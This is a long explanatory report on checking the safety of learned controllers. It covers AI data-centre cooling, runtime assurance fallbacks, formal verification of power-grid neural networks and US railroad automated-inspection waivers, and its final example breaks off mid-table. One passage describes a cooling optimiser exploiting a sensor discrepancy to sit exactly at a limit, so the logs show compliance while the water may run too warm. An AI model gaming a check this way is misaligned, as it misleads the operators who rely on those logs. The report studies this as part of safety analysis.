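In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that recommended cooling settings to data centre staff. The staff learned from the recommendations but found them laborious to carry out. By 2018, a successor was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperatures. It then chose the action predicted to use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints.

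Google listed eight safeguards. The program estimated its confidence in each action and discarded doubtful ones. It checked the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked it again on arrival. The cloud software stayed in constant contact with the plant and continuously monitored the constraints. If the AI violated a constraint, control moved automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules served as the backup, and staff could override the AI at any time.

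The reported improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google measured it against the plants' past performance, so changes in weather, load or equipment could account for part of it. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that an earlier claim, that the 2016 recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40%, was criticized for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

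Gamble and Gao did not report how often any safeguard had activated. They explained that Google had confined the AI to a narrow operating range for safety and planned to save more energy by widening the range as the technology matured. A good safety record in the narrow range would be limited evidence that the AI would operate safely in the wider one.

### Two trials against a tuned controller

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar algorithm more rigorously in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn a high score, which here meant using little energy. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, used the algorithm to control the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

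Their program chose 12 settings under 83 constraints. Of these constraints, 59 restricted the settings themselves, so the program could guarantee them by never choosing a forbidden value. The other 24 restricted later sensor readings, such as a water temperature, which the program could only predict. It used ten neural networks to make these predictions and stayed further from the limit when their predictions differed. It then picked the action with the lowest predicted energy use, except that 5% of the time it tried a promising but uncertain action to learn from the result.

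The program and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, and discarded the two hours after each change of controller. They had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The learned program still cut energy use by 9% at the campus and 13% at the mixed-use building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these results as two field experiments, not as evidence of a lasting rollout.

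Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the machines were close to full capacity, which left the program fewer choices. A plant near full capacity also has the least spare cooling to make up for a mistake.

The learned program broke some of the 24 limits on sensor readings, about as often as the conventional controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team loosened those with Trane's help. The team relaxed others after noticing that the conventional controller routinely took actions forbidden to the AI. This was reasonable, because the building managers had never had to write their limits down so exactly. But violation counts from before and after such changes can't be compared, and someone has to judge whether each relaxed limit was a drafting error or a safety margin. The published averages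 also don't show how far the worst violation went past its limit.

One of the program's discoveries shows how an optimiser can use up a margin that nobody knew about. A temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. When the conventional controller set the chiller to 45°F, the pipe sensor read 43°F, below its limit of 45°F. The program learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy. This was harmless if the pipe sensor was right, but if the chiller sensor was right, the water was 2°F too warm even though the log showed full compliance. Recalibrating the chiller sensor could also push the water over the limit until the program learned the new relationship between the two sensors.

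### Deployment since the trials

In 2021, Meta began using a learned model to set the airflow at one of its data centre regions. The company trained the model in a physics simulator, which can include conditions missing from the historical data. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024) reports average savings of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water, while temperatures stayed within the permitted range. By 2024, Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

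Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The operator let it control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room at first, then 6, then all of them. In over 2,000 hours, the researchers saw no overheating and measured energy savings of 14 to 21%. By the rule of three, this result is still consistent with up to about 13 overheating events a year.

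The savings are also less certain than they look. The 21% comes from comparing one day in November with parts of two days in May. It also counts only the electricity used by the air-cooling units. The model tended to slow their fans and open their cold-water valves wider, which can shift some of the work to the chillers. On a small test rig, two rival learning methods used less energy than the researchers' own but let the air exceed its temperature limit, so ranking controllers by energy alone would have put one of them first.

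Newer AI data centres cool their chips with liquid. Phaidra, a company that Gao co-founded, sells learned controllers for these data centres. By the company's own figures (Phaidra, 2026), its controller reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional control. Phaidra also reports that the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the controller across its liquid-cooled data centres. According to Phaidra, conventional controllers respond three to five minutes late when thousands of chips start work together, so operators over-cool to create a "safety buffer". With a controller that responds within ten seconds, operators could run warmer water and use the saved power for computing.

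Running at a higher temperature would improve efficiency, but it would also remove the buffer that protects the plant when the learned controller fails. The conventional controller would take over after the same delay as before, but the plant would already be warmer. Chips slow down when they get too hot, so the first loss would probably be computing time, not hardware.

The Uptime Institute, which inspects and rates data centres, surveyed over 600 operators and found that only one in three would trust AI to control equipment, IEEE Spectrum reported. Expectations fell slightly in the institute's next survey, according to 01net's *Uptime Institute 16th Annual 2026 Global Data Center Survey* (2026). *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes this kind of learned control in production-scale data centres as still at an early stage.

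### Handing over while the plant can still be rescued

Google's and Trane's safeguards both included an automatic return to conventional control after the AI broke a constraint. This is enough if the constraint is set well short of the point where anything would be damaged. Runtime assurance is stricter, because a trusted monitor lets the learned controller act only while a simple fallback could still keep the plant safe.

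The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple backup that engineers can verify. To decide when to switch, engineers define the plant's safe states and, within them, a smaller recovery region from which the backup can always regain control without leaving the safe states. The system switches to the backup at the edge of the recovery region, as *Certified Control* (2021) explains. Engineers still need to trust the monitor, the switch and the backup, but they don't need a mathematical proof about the neural network.

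Suppose a server room must stay at or below 27°C. Without cooling it warms by 0.5°C a minute, and the fallback needs 4 minutes to take effect. The room can warm by 2°C during that time, so

latest handover temperature = 27 − (0.5 × 4) = 25°C.

Over the next few years, a valve stiffens and a pump wears until the fallback needs 8 minutes. The room can warm by 4°C in that time, so handover must happen by 23°C. If nobody lowers the setting from 25°C, the next loss of cooling will take the room to 29°C.

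Other changes have the same effect. Denser servers might double the rate of warming. A monitor that checks the temperature only every five minutes, the interval at which Google's controller worked, might not detect that it has passed 25°C until it is almost 2.5°C higher.

| Condition of the room | Handover must come by | Peak if the setting stays at 25°C |
|---|---|---|
| As first tested | 25°C | 27°C |
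| Fallback takes 8 minutes | 23°C | 29°C |
| Room warms by 1°C a minute | 23°C | 29°C |
| Both changes | 19°C | 33°C |
| As first tested, but with checks every 5 minutes | 22.5°C | 29.5°C |

If the required handover temperature is below the room's normal temperature, as 19°C probably is, the fallback can no longer protect the room. The operator then has to repair the fallback, reduce the load or run the room colder.

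None of this appears in the logs while the learned controller works well. If it keeps the room at 24°C, the monitor never triggers and the fallback never runs, so nobody finds out that the fallback has become slower. Over-cooling can hide the same fault. In a room kept at 22°C, even the 8-minute fallback would hold the peak to 26°C if it started as soon as cooling failed. At 24°C, it would let the room reach 28°C. Raising the temperature to save energy may therefore make a previously harmless fault in the fallback dangerous.

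Researchers have tried to make the switching point less dependent on old measurements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the fallback is safe with checks during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) emphasizes that safe switching depends on how engineers describe the region from which the fallback can recover, and that simple fixed descriptions tend to be overcautious. An overcautious description wastes energy because the fallback takes over too often. But a calculation made during operation can still be wrong if it assumes that a worn pump performs like a new one.

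### What an energy trial leaves unmeasured

Alternating two controllers from day to day is a fair way to compare their energy use, but it cannot show which one wears the plant out faster. Both controllers use the same machines, so damage caused by one is still there when the other takes over. Luo and colleagues' program could plausibly change how the plant wears, since it saved energy partly by making the cooling towers work harder so that the chillers could work less. Chillers lose capacity over months to years as scale and dirt build up inside them. To compare wear, an operator would need separate but similar plants, each under one controller for several years, with records of starts, running hours, repairs and lost capacity.

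Fallback readiness is easy to overlook because the trial keeps the fallback in working order. The conventional controller ran the plant every other day, so any fault in it would soon have been noticed. That regular use ends when the learned controller takes over permanently. The trial's handovers were also planned. The researchers sensibly left the two hours after each handover out of the energy comparison, but those hours would show how well the plant switches between controllers. An operator could keep the records from those hours and analyse them separately with little extra work.

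Three months of ordinary operation probably won't include rare faults, so these need deliberate tests. Staff can feed the monitor a stuck sensor reading, cut the link to the cloud or simulate a failed pump, and check whether control transfers in time.

### What to retest, and how often

Staff need to measure the fallback's response time regularly in the real room. In the example, they could cool the room to 21°C, switch off the normal cooling and time the fallback. The room would peak at 23°C with a healthy fallback and at 25°C with the worn one, both safely below the limit. If the fallback did not start, staff would have 12 minutes to restore normal cooling. The tests should cover the hottest weather and the heaviest load that staff can safely manage, because a fallback that works in March may be too weak in August.

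How often to test depends on how fast the equipment deteriorates. If the response time can grow by up to a minute each quarter, the safe handover temperature falls by up to 0.5°C between quarterly tests. The operator can allow for this by setting the handover temperature 0.5°C below the value the latest test supports.

A timing test may not show how likely the fallback is to fail to start. Even after forty successful quarterly tests, which take ten years at one site, the chance of failure could still be about 7% per attempt. Operators with many similar sites can pool their results to learn faster. Seldom-used machines need particular attention. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes cooling designs in which chillers might run only a few days a year, and those would be the hottest days, when a failed start matters most.

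Staff should remeasure how fast the room warms whenever they add servers or change the airflow. They should check the monitor's temperature sensors against a separate reference instrument, since the learned controller may have adapted to the sensors' errors. After every software update, they should test the monitor and the switch together by giving the monitor a false high reading and confirming that the fallback takes control.

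The learned model needs its own tests after retraining. Early versions of Luo and colleagues' model predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the settings the model was supposed to choose, because the conventional controller had hardly varied those settings in the training data. The usual accuracy score did not reveal the problem. The team found it by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected. This check became the main test for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

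## Mathematical proofs about neural networks for power grids

The cooling researchers changed one setting at a time, which checks a neural network only at the points someone chooses to try. Formal verification proves mathematically what a network can do for every input in a stated range. It suits power grids because engineers can write many of a grid's safety limits as equations. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) introduced what they believed was the first such method for power systems. It applies to networks that classify the state of a grid as safe or unsafe. Much of the later work concerns networks that calculate how much each power station should generate.

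### Why researchers want a faster solver

Grid operators and electricity markets use a calculation called optimal power flow to find the cheapest generation that meets demand without overloading a power line or pushing a generator past its limits. The full version, AC optimal power flow, includes voltages, and its nonlinear equations are slow to solve. Engineers often use a simpler version, DC optimal power flow, which treats voltages as constant and makes the equations linear. As wind and solar power make the grid less predictable, operators need to solve the problem more often and for many more scenarios.

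A neural network trained on thousands of solved cases can compute a generation plan directly from the demand at each location. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier networks that solved the DC problem about 100 times faster than a conventional solver. For the AC problem, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of 40 to 140 times with one design and about 6,800 to 60,000 times with another. A batch of scenarios that takes a conventional solver a day would take about ten minutes at 140 times the speed and under two seconds at 60,000 times.

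A conventional solver requires its answer to meet every line limit. The network is only trained to reproduce past answers, so a small error can put a line over its limit.

### A line that passes every test

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which is written max(0, x). Suppose a network with two of these units determines the flow on a power line, where x is the demand in a nearby town, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

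flow = 50 + 100·max(0, x) − 200·max(0, x − 0.5) MW.

The line's limit is 95 MW. An engineer tests the network at x = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 and gets flows of 50, 75, 75 and 50 MW, all at least 20 MW below the limit. But the flow exceeds the limit whenever x is between 0.45 and 0.55, and it reaches 100 MW at x = 0.5.

Random testing would soon find this fault, since 29 tests have a 95% chance of hitting that tenth of the range. It works much less well when there are many inputs. If a violation occurred only when ten loads were each within a particular tenth of their range, random testing would find it about once in every ten billion tests.

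To prove the worst case, engineers rewrite the network as an optimisation problem. They call the second unit's output z and give it a switch b, which must be 0 or 1. Four conditions then reproduce the unit exactly:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ x − 0.5
- z ≤ 0.5b
- z ≤ x − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − b)

If b is 0, z must be 0 and x must be at most 0.5, so the flow is 50 + 100x. If b is 1, z must equal x − 0.5 and x must be at least 0.5, so the flow is 150 − 100x. The flow peaks at 100 MW in both cases. The first unit needs no switch because x is never negative, so these two cases cover every allowed input and the worst violation is exactly 5 MW. The solution also identifies the input that causes this violation, which engineers can add to the training data.

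A problem like this, with linear conditions and some variables restricted to whole numbers, is called a mixed-integer linear program. A network with 150 units can need 150 switches, which have more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. Solvers avoid trying most of them by calculating an upper limit on the violation for a whole group of combinations. If they have already found a violation larger than this limit, they can discard the group.

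### Worst cases that 100,000 samples missed

Venzke and colleagues applied this method to DC optimal power flow on seven standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect). They let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For each grid, they solved 100,000 randomly chosen cases, used 80% of them to train neural networks of 150 units and kept the rest for testing. They compared the worst violation in all 100,000 cases with the proven worst case. The figures below cover five of the grids, and each is an average over five networks.

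| Grid | Generator limits: worst in samples | Generator limits: proven worst | Line limits: worst in samples | Line limits: proven worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 39 buses | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW | 37.2 MW | 120.0 MW |
| 57 buses | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 buses | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 300 buses | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

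The proven worst case averaged 6.7 times the worst sample across all seven grids, and it was 32.7 times the worst sample for line limits on the 118-bus grid. On the 57-bus grid, the method proved that no allowed input could overload a line.

An operator who judged these networks by cost alone would have seen almost nothing wrong. On the 118-bus grid, the proven worst extra cost was only 1.6% of the cost of running the grid at full load, but the worst generator violation equalled 23.5% of the grid's maximum demand.

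Many of the worst violations had the same cause. The network sets every generator except one, and the last generator makes up the difference between supply and demand, so it absorbs the combined error of all the others. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks. In 24 of the 35, the worst line overload was on a line connected directly to that generator's bus.

The worst cases also occurred at the edges of the permitted range of demand. On three grids, removing 8 percentage points from each end of the range cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. An operator could therefore train a network on loads from 60% to 100% and use it only from 68% to 92%. But another method would have to cover loads above 92%, when the grid has the least room for error.

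Some of the proven worst cases may never happen. Because the loads are allowed to vary independently, the range includes situations where one district is at full demand and its neighbour is at 60%. An operator can add conditions that exclude implausible combinations, but someone has to justify each exclusion. Before Winter Storm Elliott, for example, it might have seemed reasonable to exclude extreme cold at Christmas.

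The proofs may also miss some inputs. To make the problem smaller, Venzke and colleagues fixed the switches of the units that were always on or always off in 100,000 samples, about 56% of them. One of these units might still switch for some other input, and the optimisation would then leave that input out. The result covers the whole range only if someone separately proves that the fixed units cannot switch.

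### Larger grids and faster verifiers

Mixed-integer programs become impractical for large networks, and the AC equations make them harder still because they multiply voltages and currents together. Newer verifiers work with straight lines instead of switches. In the example, the line α(x − 0.5) never rises above the second unit's output as long as α is between 0 and 1. Replacing the unit with this line therefore gives a ceiling on the flow:

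flow ≤ 50 + 100x − 200α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0, the ceiling reaches 150 MW at x = 1, which is correct but too high to be useful. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the ceiling is exactly 100 MW. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes and splits the problem into smaller parts when the ceiling is still too high. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) attributes the verifier's speed to graphics processors, which can work on many of these parts at once.

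Giraud and colleagues used this verifier on AC networks for grids of 57 to 793 buses. They also included a quick version of the ceiling calculation in training, so the network learned to reduce its worst possible violation as well as its average error. On the 793-bus grid, this lowered the proven ceiling on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35 times the nominal voltage. The initial figure is physically absurd and mostly reflects how loose the ceiling was. Even the lower ceiling is far too large for a real grid, where operators normally keep voltages within several percent of nominal.

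These ceilings are less exact than the earlier DC results because the verifier had to stop after 100 or 300 seconds, depending on the grid. The improved 793-bus network's worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases was 5% of nominal voltage, so its true worst case lies between 5% and the 35% ceiling. More computing time might narrow that gap.

On the 793-bus grid, the improved training lowered the network's match with active power demand at individual buses from 89.5% to 84.9%. The proofs by Giraud and colleagues did not cover this mismatch, which can mean disconnecting customers when it occurs at a bus without a generator.

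These results come from the faster of their two designs, which predicts the voltage at every bus. The slower one predicts only generator settings and passes them to a conventional solver, which calculates the rest of the grid's state and ensures that supply matches demand. The verifier cannot analyse that solver, so the proofs for this design cover generators but not line flows. On the 300-bus grid, training against the worst generator violations reduced them, but the worst line overload in the tests was larger than with ordinary training.

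AC optimal power flow is also one of the problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), where verifiers must determine whether a network's worst violations stay within a set tolerance.

Some recent methods can find dangerous inputs but cannot prove that there are none. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that choose which lines to switch off to prevent wildfires. An exact solution takes over 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, and operators have less than a day to decide. The paper's search for inputs that would force the operator to disconnect the most demand always found worse cases than random sampling did. The true worst case is at least as bad as those the search found, and could be worse.

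Exact proofs become difficult even on small grids when they have to include a step that corrects the neural network's answer. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* (2026) reports the exact worst case for a network with such a step on grids with 3 and 14 buses. On a 37-bus grid, the gap between the worst case found and the proven upper limit was still at least 55%.

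### What a proof leaves out

The grid model used in a proof may be wrong. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) warns that modelling errors can cause false alarms or hide a real problem. It adds that it is not uncommon for operators to set limits using one model and check them using another. Suppose a proof shows that a line with a 95 MW limit never carries more than 92 MW. If the real flow is 5% higher than the model predicts, the line could carry 96.6 MW. The operator can allow for a 5% error by proving a stricter limit of about 90 MW, but needs measurements from the real grid to know how large the error could be.

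The proof also covers only inputs within the declared range. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% of maximum load because higher loads often left no solution without disconnecting customers, so their guarantee stops at roughly the load where an emergency would start. Drift monitoring can warn that demand is approaching this limit. Software can also easily detect an input outside the range and switch to a conventional solver, which is a simple form of runtime assurance. The conventional solver then has to produce an answer in time during the emergency.

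A grid's layout changes whenever a line fails or closes for maintenance, but Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed layout. Their 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so there are 186 ways to lose one line and 17,205 ways to lose two. Their calculations took 4.8 minutes per network on a laptop, averaged over all the grids. At that rate, verifying one network for each single loss would take about 15 hours, and verifying one for each double loss would take about 57 days. Faster computers would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the grid. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) addresses a related problem across many layouts, but uses sampling to check medium-sized grids because formal verification becomes too demanding.

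Retraining invalidates the proof because it changes the numbers inside the network. Suppose an engineer repairs the example so that the flow is 50 + 80·max(0, x) − 160·max(0, x − 0.5), which peaks at 90 MW. If later training raises the 80 to 92, the peak becomes 96 MW, but the original four tests still pass. This gap is the easiest to close because a computer can repeat the proof after every update. An operator that retrains monthly, as Elia does with its reserve models, would need to require a successful proof before installing each new version.

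### Whether to require guarantees

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme to develop AI with mathematical safety guarantees. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, the programme's director, Dalrymple (2025), argues that for power grids "'probably safe' isn't good enough". Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations, and fixing one problem can create another. For example, a rule against shutting down a power plant during high demand could also block a necessary emergency shutdown. Dalrymple wants AI developers to supply a mathematical proof of safety, which a separate program would check before deployment. Continuous monitoring would then check that real conditions still match the proof's assumptions.

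The statistics of rare failures support him. The target he mentions for nuclear systems is a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. A failure-free record can hardly demonstrate that, but a proof can rule out one kind of failure in advance. Guarantees could also speed up adoption. According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a research project on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, the lack of safety guarantees prevents grid operators from using one promising form of learned control.

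The main objection is that existing proofs cover a small part of a working grid. They concern one network at one moment, and Giraud and colleagues leave for future work limits that extend over time, such as how fast a generator can change its output. A working grid also has protective equipment, communication links and staff, and large grids have many thousands of buses. Dalrymple accepts that significant work remains before his approach is ready for critical infrastructure. ARIA has since narrowed the programme. Its *Safeguarded AI* page describes a shift in May 2026 towards building tools and applying them to cybersecurity, although it still lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration.

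A rule that demanded proofs for whole operating systems would therefore amount to a ban for now, while one that accepted any proof would encourage suppliers to prove whatever was easiest, such as a limit on extra cost. A useful rule would have to specify the safety limits, range of demand and grid layouts that the proof must cover.

For optimal power flow, an easier safeguard than a proof is to run each plan through a conventional power flow calculation and check the limits before using it. Giraud and colleagues' slower design already includes this calculation and is still 40 to 140 times faster than solving the full problem. The check can catch a bad plan even after retraining or a change of layout, provided that the grid model is up to date. But it cannot supply a better plan, so the operator still needs a conventional solver for the cases that fail. If those cases are concentrated in hours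 of peak demand, the network will save time on ordinary days but cause delays when operators have the least time to spare. Proofs are most valuable where a network acts too quickly for anyone to check each answer, or where no fallback could respond in time.

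## Automated inspection of railway track in the United States

American freight railroads want to replace some visual track inspections with automated measurement. On faster main lines, federal rules require an inspector to walk the track or ride slowly along it twice a week, and these inspections are part of the safety margin. Since 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which enforces the rules, has allowed some cuts in visual inspections and refused others, and federal appeals courts have ruled on the dispute three times.

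### What the machines measure

The dispute is mostly about track geometry, meaning the distance between the rails, their relative height, and how straight and level they are. A track geometry measurement system records these with optical and inertial sensors on a rail vehicle. Some systems need a crew, while others run unattended on ordinary trains. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) lists their tolerance for the distance between rails as 0.04 inches. An inspector on foot with good hand tools can probably measure it only to within an eighth of an inch.

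In conventional measurement, a sensor takes a reading and a computer compares it with a limit in the regulations. Machine learning is used in other tools, such as camera systems that photograph the track and identify its components or flag changes since the last run. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) found that these newer tools had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as the required visual inspections. It also concluded that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by the rules.

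The railroads' case for fewer visual inspections therefore rests on geometry measurement, not a learned model. They still have to establish what their system misses, as does any operator who wants to drop an old check because of a new AI tool. This should be easier for the railroads, because engineers know exactly what a geometry system measures.

### Six test programmes

From 2018, FRA approved test programmes at six large railroads. With each new phase, a programme added geometry runs and allowed fewer visual inspections. A railroad had to meet safety targets before starting the next phase. FRA inspectors made their own visual inspections at the start, and the agency compared the railroads' findings with its inspectors' results and with data from its own measurement vehicles.

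| Railroad | Length of programme | Last phase reached |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 28 months | 5 of 5 |
| Norfolk Southern | 18 months | 3 of 3 |
| Canadian National | 31 months | 3 of 4 |
| Union Pacific | 29 months | 2 of 2 |
| CSX | 32 months | 2 of 3 |
| Canadian Pacific | 27 months | 2 of 2, after it dropped a third |

The railroads had asked for 12 to 18 months, and none finished on time. Railroads that reached a phase did not always make the cuts it allowed. CSX, for example, never went below two visual inspections a week.

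The most quoted results come from BNSF's test on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming. Smith (2023), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, reports BNSF's own figures of 4.54 defects found per 100 miles with automated inspection and 0.01 with manual inspection. He also cites an FRA finding that the machines identified 200 defects for every one that inspectors saw.

These ratios are probably weak evidence about defects other than those in track geometry. At 0.01 defects per 100 miles, inspectors who covered the whole test territory twice a week would find about one every four weeks. That seems too few if the count included every rotten tie, loose joint and blocked drain.

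The accident record is also weak evidence. FRA reported in November 2021 that no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on any test territory. By the rule of three, 28 months without one on BNSF's territory is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3 a year. Extra geometry runs are also most likely to prevent geometry derailments, so if fewer visual inspections caused harm, it would more likely appear in derailments with other causes, such as a broken switch.

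Nationally, derailments caused by track fell from 4,780 in 1978 to 382 in 2020. FRA attributes part of the decline to automated inspection, but for most of that period railroads used it in addition to the full schedule of visual inspections.

### Refusals and court rulings

In January 2021, FRA let BNSF continue with fewer visual inspections on the test territory and extend the practice to its 4,635-mile route between Chicago and Los Angeles. BNSF soon asked to add another 4,717 miles. FRA refused in March 2022 because an advisory committee of railroads, unions and others was still working on a common approach. FRA also turned down a similar request from Norfolk Southern that year.

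BNSF challenged FRA's refusal in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which ruled in March 2023 that FRA had barely given a reason. FRA refused again that June with a longer explanation. The committee's work on track inspection ended in March 2024 without agreement. In June 2024, the court ordered FRA to grant the extension.

The second ruling, by Smith (2024), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, contains the most useful statement of what the evidence has to show. Railroads can already use automated inspection as much as they like without a waiver, so the right comparison is between automated inspection with the full visual schedule and automated inspection with a reduced one. A ratio of 200 to one doesn't settle that comparison, because both options include automated inspection. The answer depends on how many defects the dropped visual inspections would have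 caught, and how dangerous those defects were.

FRA had demanded proof that the change would improve safety, but the law requires only that a waiver be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". The court called the earlier waiver "an unqualified success" and held that FRA had promised to extend it if it went well. Judge Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but objected to the court ordering the extension. He pointed out that FRA could have cited safety problems that take years to appear, but had not.

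The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had meanwhile tried to settle the matter by regulation. Its *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) proposed requiring at least three geometry inspections a year on many lines, and called the technology "not a substitute" for visual inspection. FRA's research indicated that the affected railroads were already measuring geometry that often and carrying out every required visual inspection. According to Worrell's *FRA NPRMs Target Automated Track Inspection, Defect Remediation and Waivers*, a companion proposal would have restricted waivers.

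### Which defects the machines miss

The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, supports automated inspection as an addition to visual inspection. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) quotes the union's claim that machines can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a human being. In its 2023 refusal, FRA listed problems that automated inspection cannot detect directly, including poor drainage, vegetation, bad crossties, defective joint bars, and faults in switches and crossings.

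The union's 26% and the railroads' 200 to one can both be true. If the 26% counts kinds of defect in the rulebook, geometry defects could be a minority of those kinds but most of the defects found in a measurement run. Neither figure measures how many derailments each kind causes.

FRA had told the union in 2019 that most of the defects the union named also change the track's geometry, so the machine would detect them. It said the remaining visual inspections would find the others before they became dangerous. BNSF later made a similar point about the inspections that its waiver still required. This argument is reasonable for defects that develop slowly, but relying on it means finding them later. A rotten tie eventually lets the rails spread, which a machine can measure, but an inspector may see the rot months earlier.

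The railroads add that machines can detect a trend before it becomes a defect, so railroads can send inspectors where the risk is highest and expose fewer people to injury on the track. Visual inspection can also miss defects. Three people died when an Amtrak train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, in 2021. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that, according to federal investigators, the inspector had probably missed defects because of his workload. Fewer routine trips might give inspectors more time for each one, but not if the railroad also cuts the number of inspectors.

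### The 2025 waiver

In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads requested a waiver for all its members. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December and opened the waiver to other railroads, including commuter lines.

| | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections, normally twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
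| Geometry measurement | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to deal with the most serious geometry defects | 48 hours | Immediately on notification |
| Time to deal with other geometry defects | 72 hours | 24 hours from notification |
| Return to normal visual inspections if defect rates are too high | After two months | From the next inspection week |

To keep the waiver, a railroad must have, per 100 miles tested, no more than 2.0 geometry defects and no more than 0.1 of the most serious ones, which would require lowering the track's speed class by two or more steps. Monthly reports must list each defect, its location, and whether a machine or an inspector found it. Railroads must report every derailment on the affected track within 24 hours. The waiver lasts five years, but FRA will consider after the first year whether to allow further cuts.

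FRA wrote that it still needed data to confirm the railroads' claims about earlier detection, fewer injuries and better efficiency. A railroad that keeps inspecting twice a week cannot show from its record that one inspection a week is enough. But each railroad proposes which lines the waiver would cover, so it could choose its best-maintained track, and a low derailment rate there would not show that the same schedule was safe elsewhere.

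Aii's *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* reports that Union Pacific and BNSF started in spring 2026, CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August. CSX planned to include more than 4,500 miles of track, according to FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*. Two trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect. The company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region, so the derailments don't count as evidence against the reduced schedule.

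Opponents have also gone to Congress. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) proposed writing the twice-weekly inspection schedule into law and banning any waiver whose alternative method fails to detect every recognised defect. No method, including visual inspection, could meet that standard.

### Parallel running

Parallel running means inspecting the same track with the old and new methods at about the same time and comparing the results. The union wanted full visual inspections to continue during BNSF's test, and it went to court when FRA suspended the requirement. FRA replied that it was "not possible to test the effectiveness" of new combinations while the existing schedule continued. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division v. Department of Transportation* (2019).

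FRA was right that a railroad can't test the effect of fewer inspections without reducing them. But a railroad can first run both automated and visual inspections in full for a year and compare the results to see what each method misses while the other is there to catch it. CSX did something close to this for 32 months by never reducing its visual inspections. Matching its records defect by defect could show what each method missed.

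Parallel running can even give an estimate of the defects that both methods missed. The technique is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Suppose a machine finds 80 defects on a stretch of track, inspectors find 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The machine found 48 of the inspectors' 60, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the defects, its 80 finds imply a total of

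80 × 60 / 48 = 100.

| | Inspectors found it | Inspectors missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine found it | 48 | 32 | 80 |
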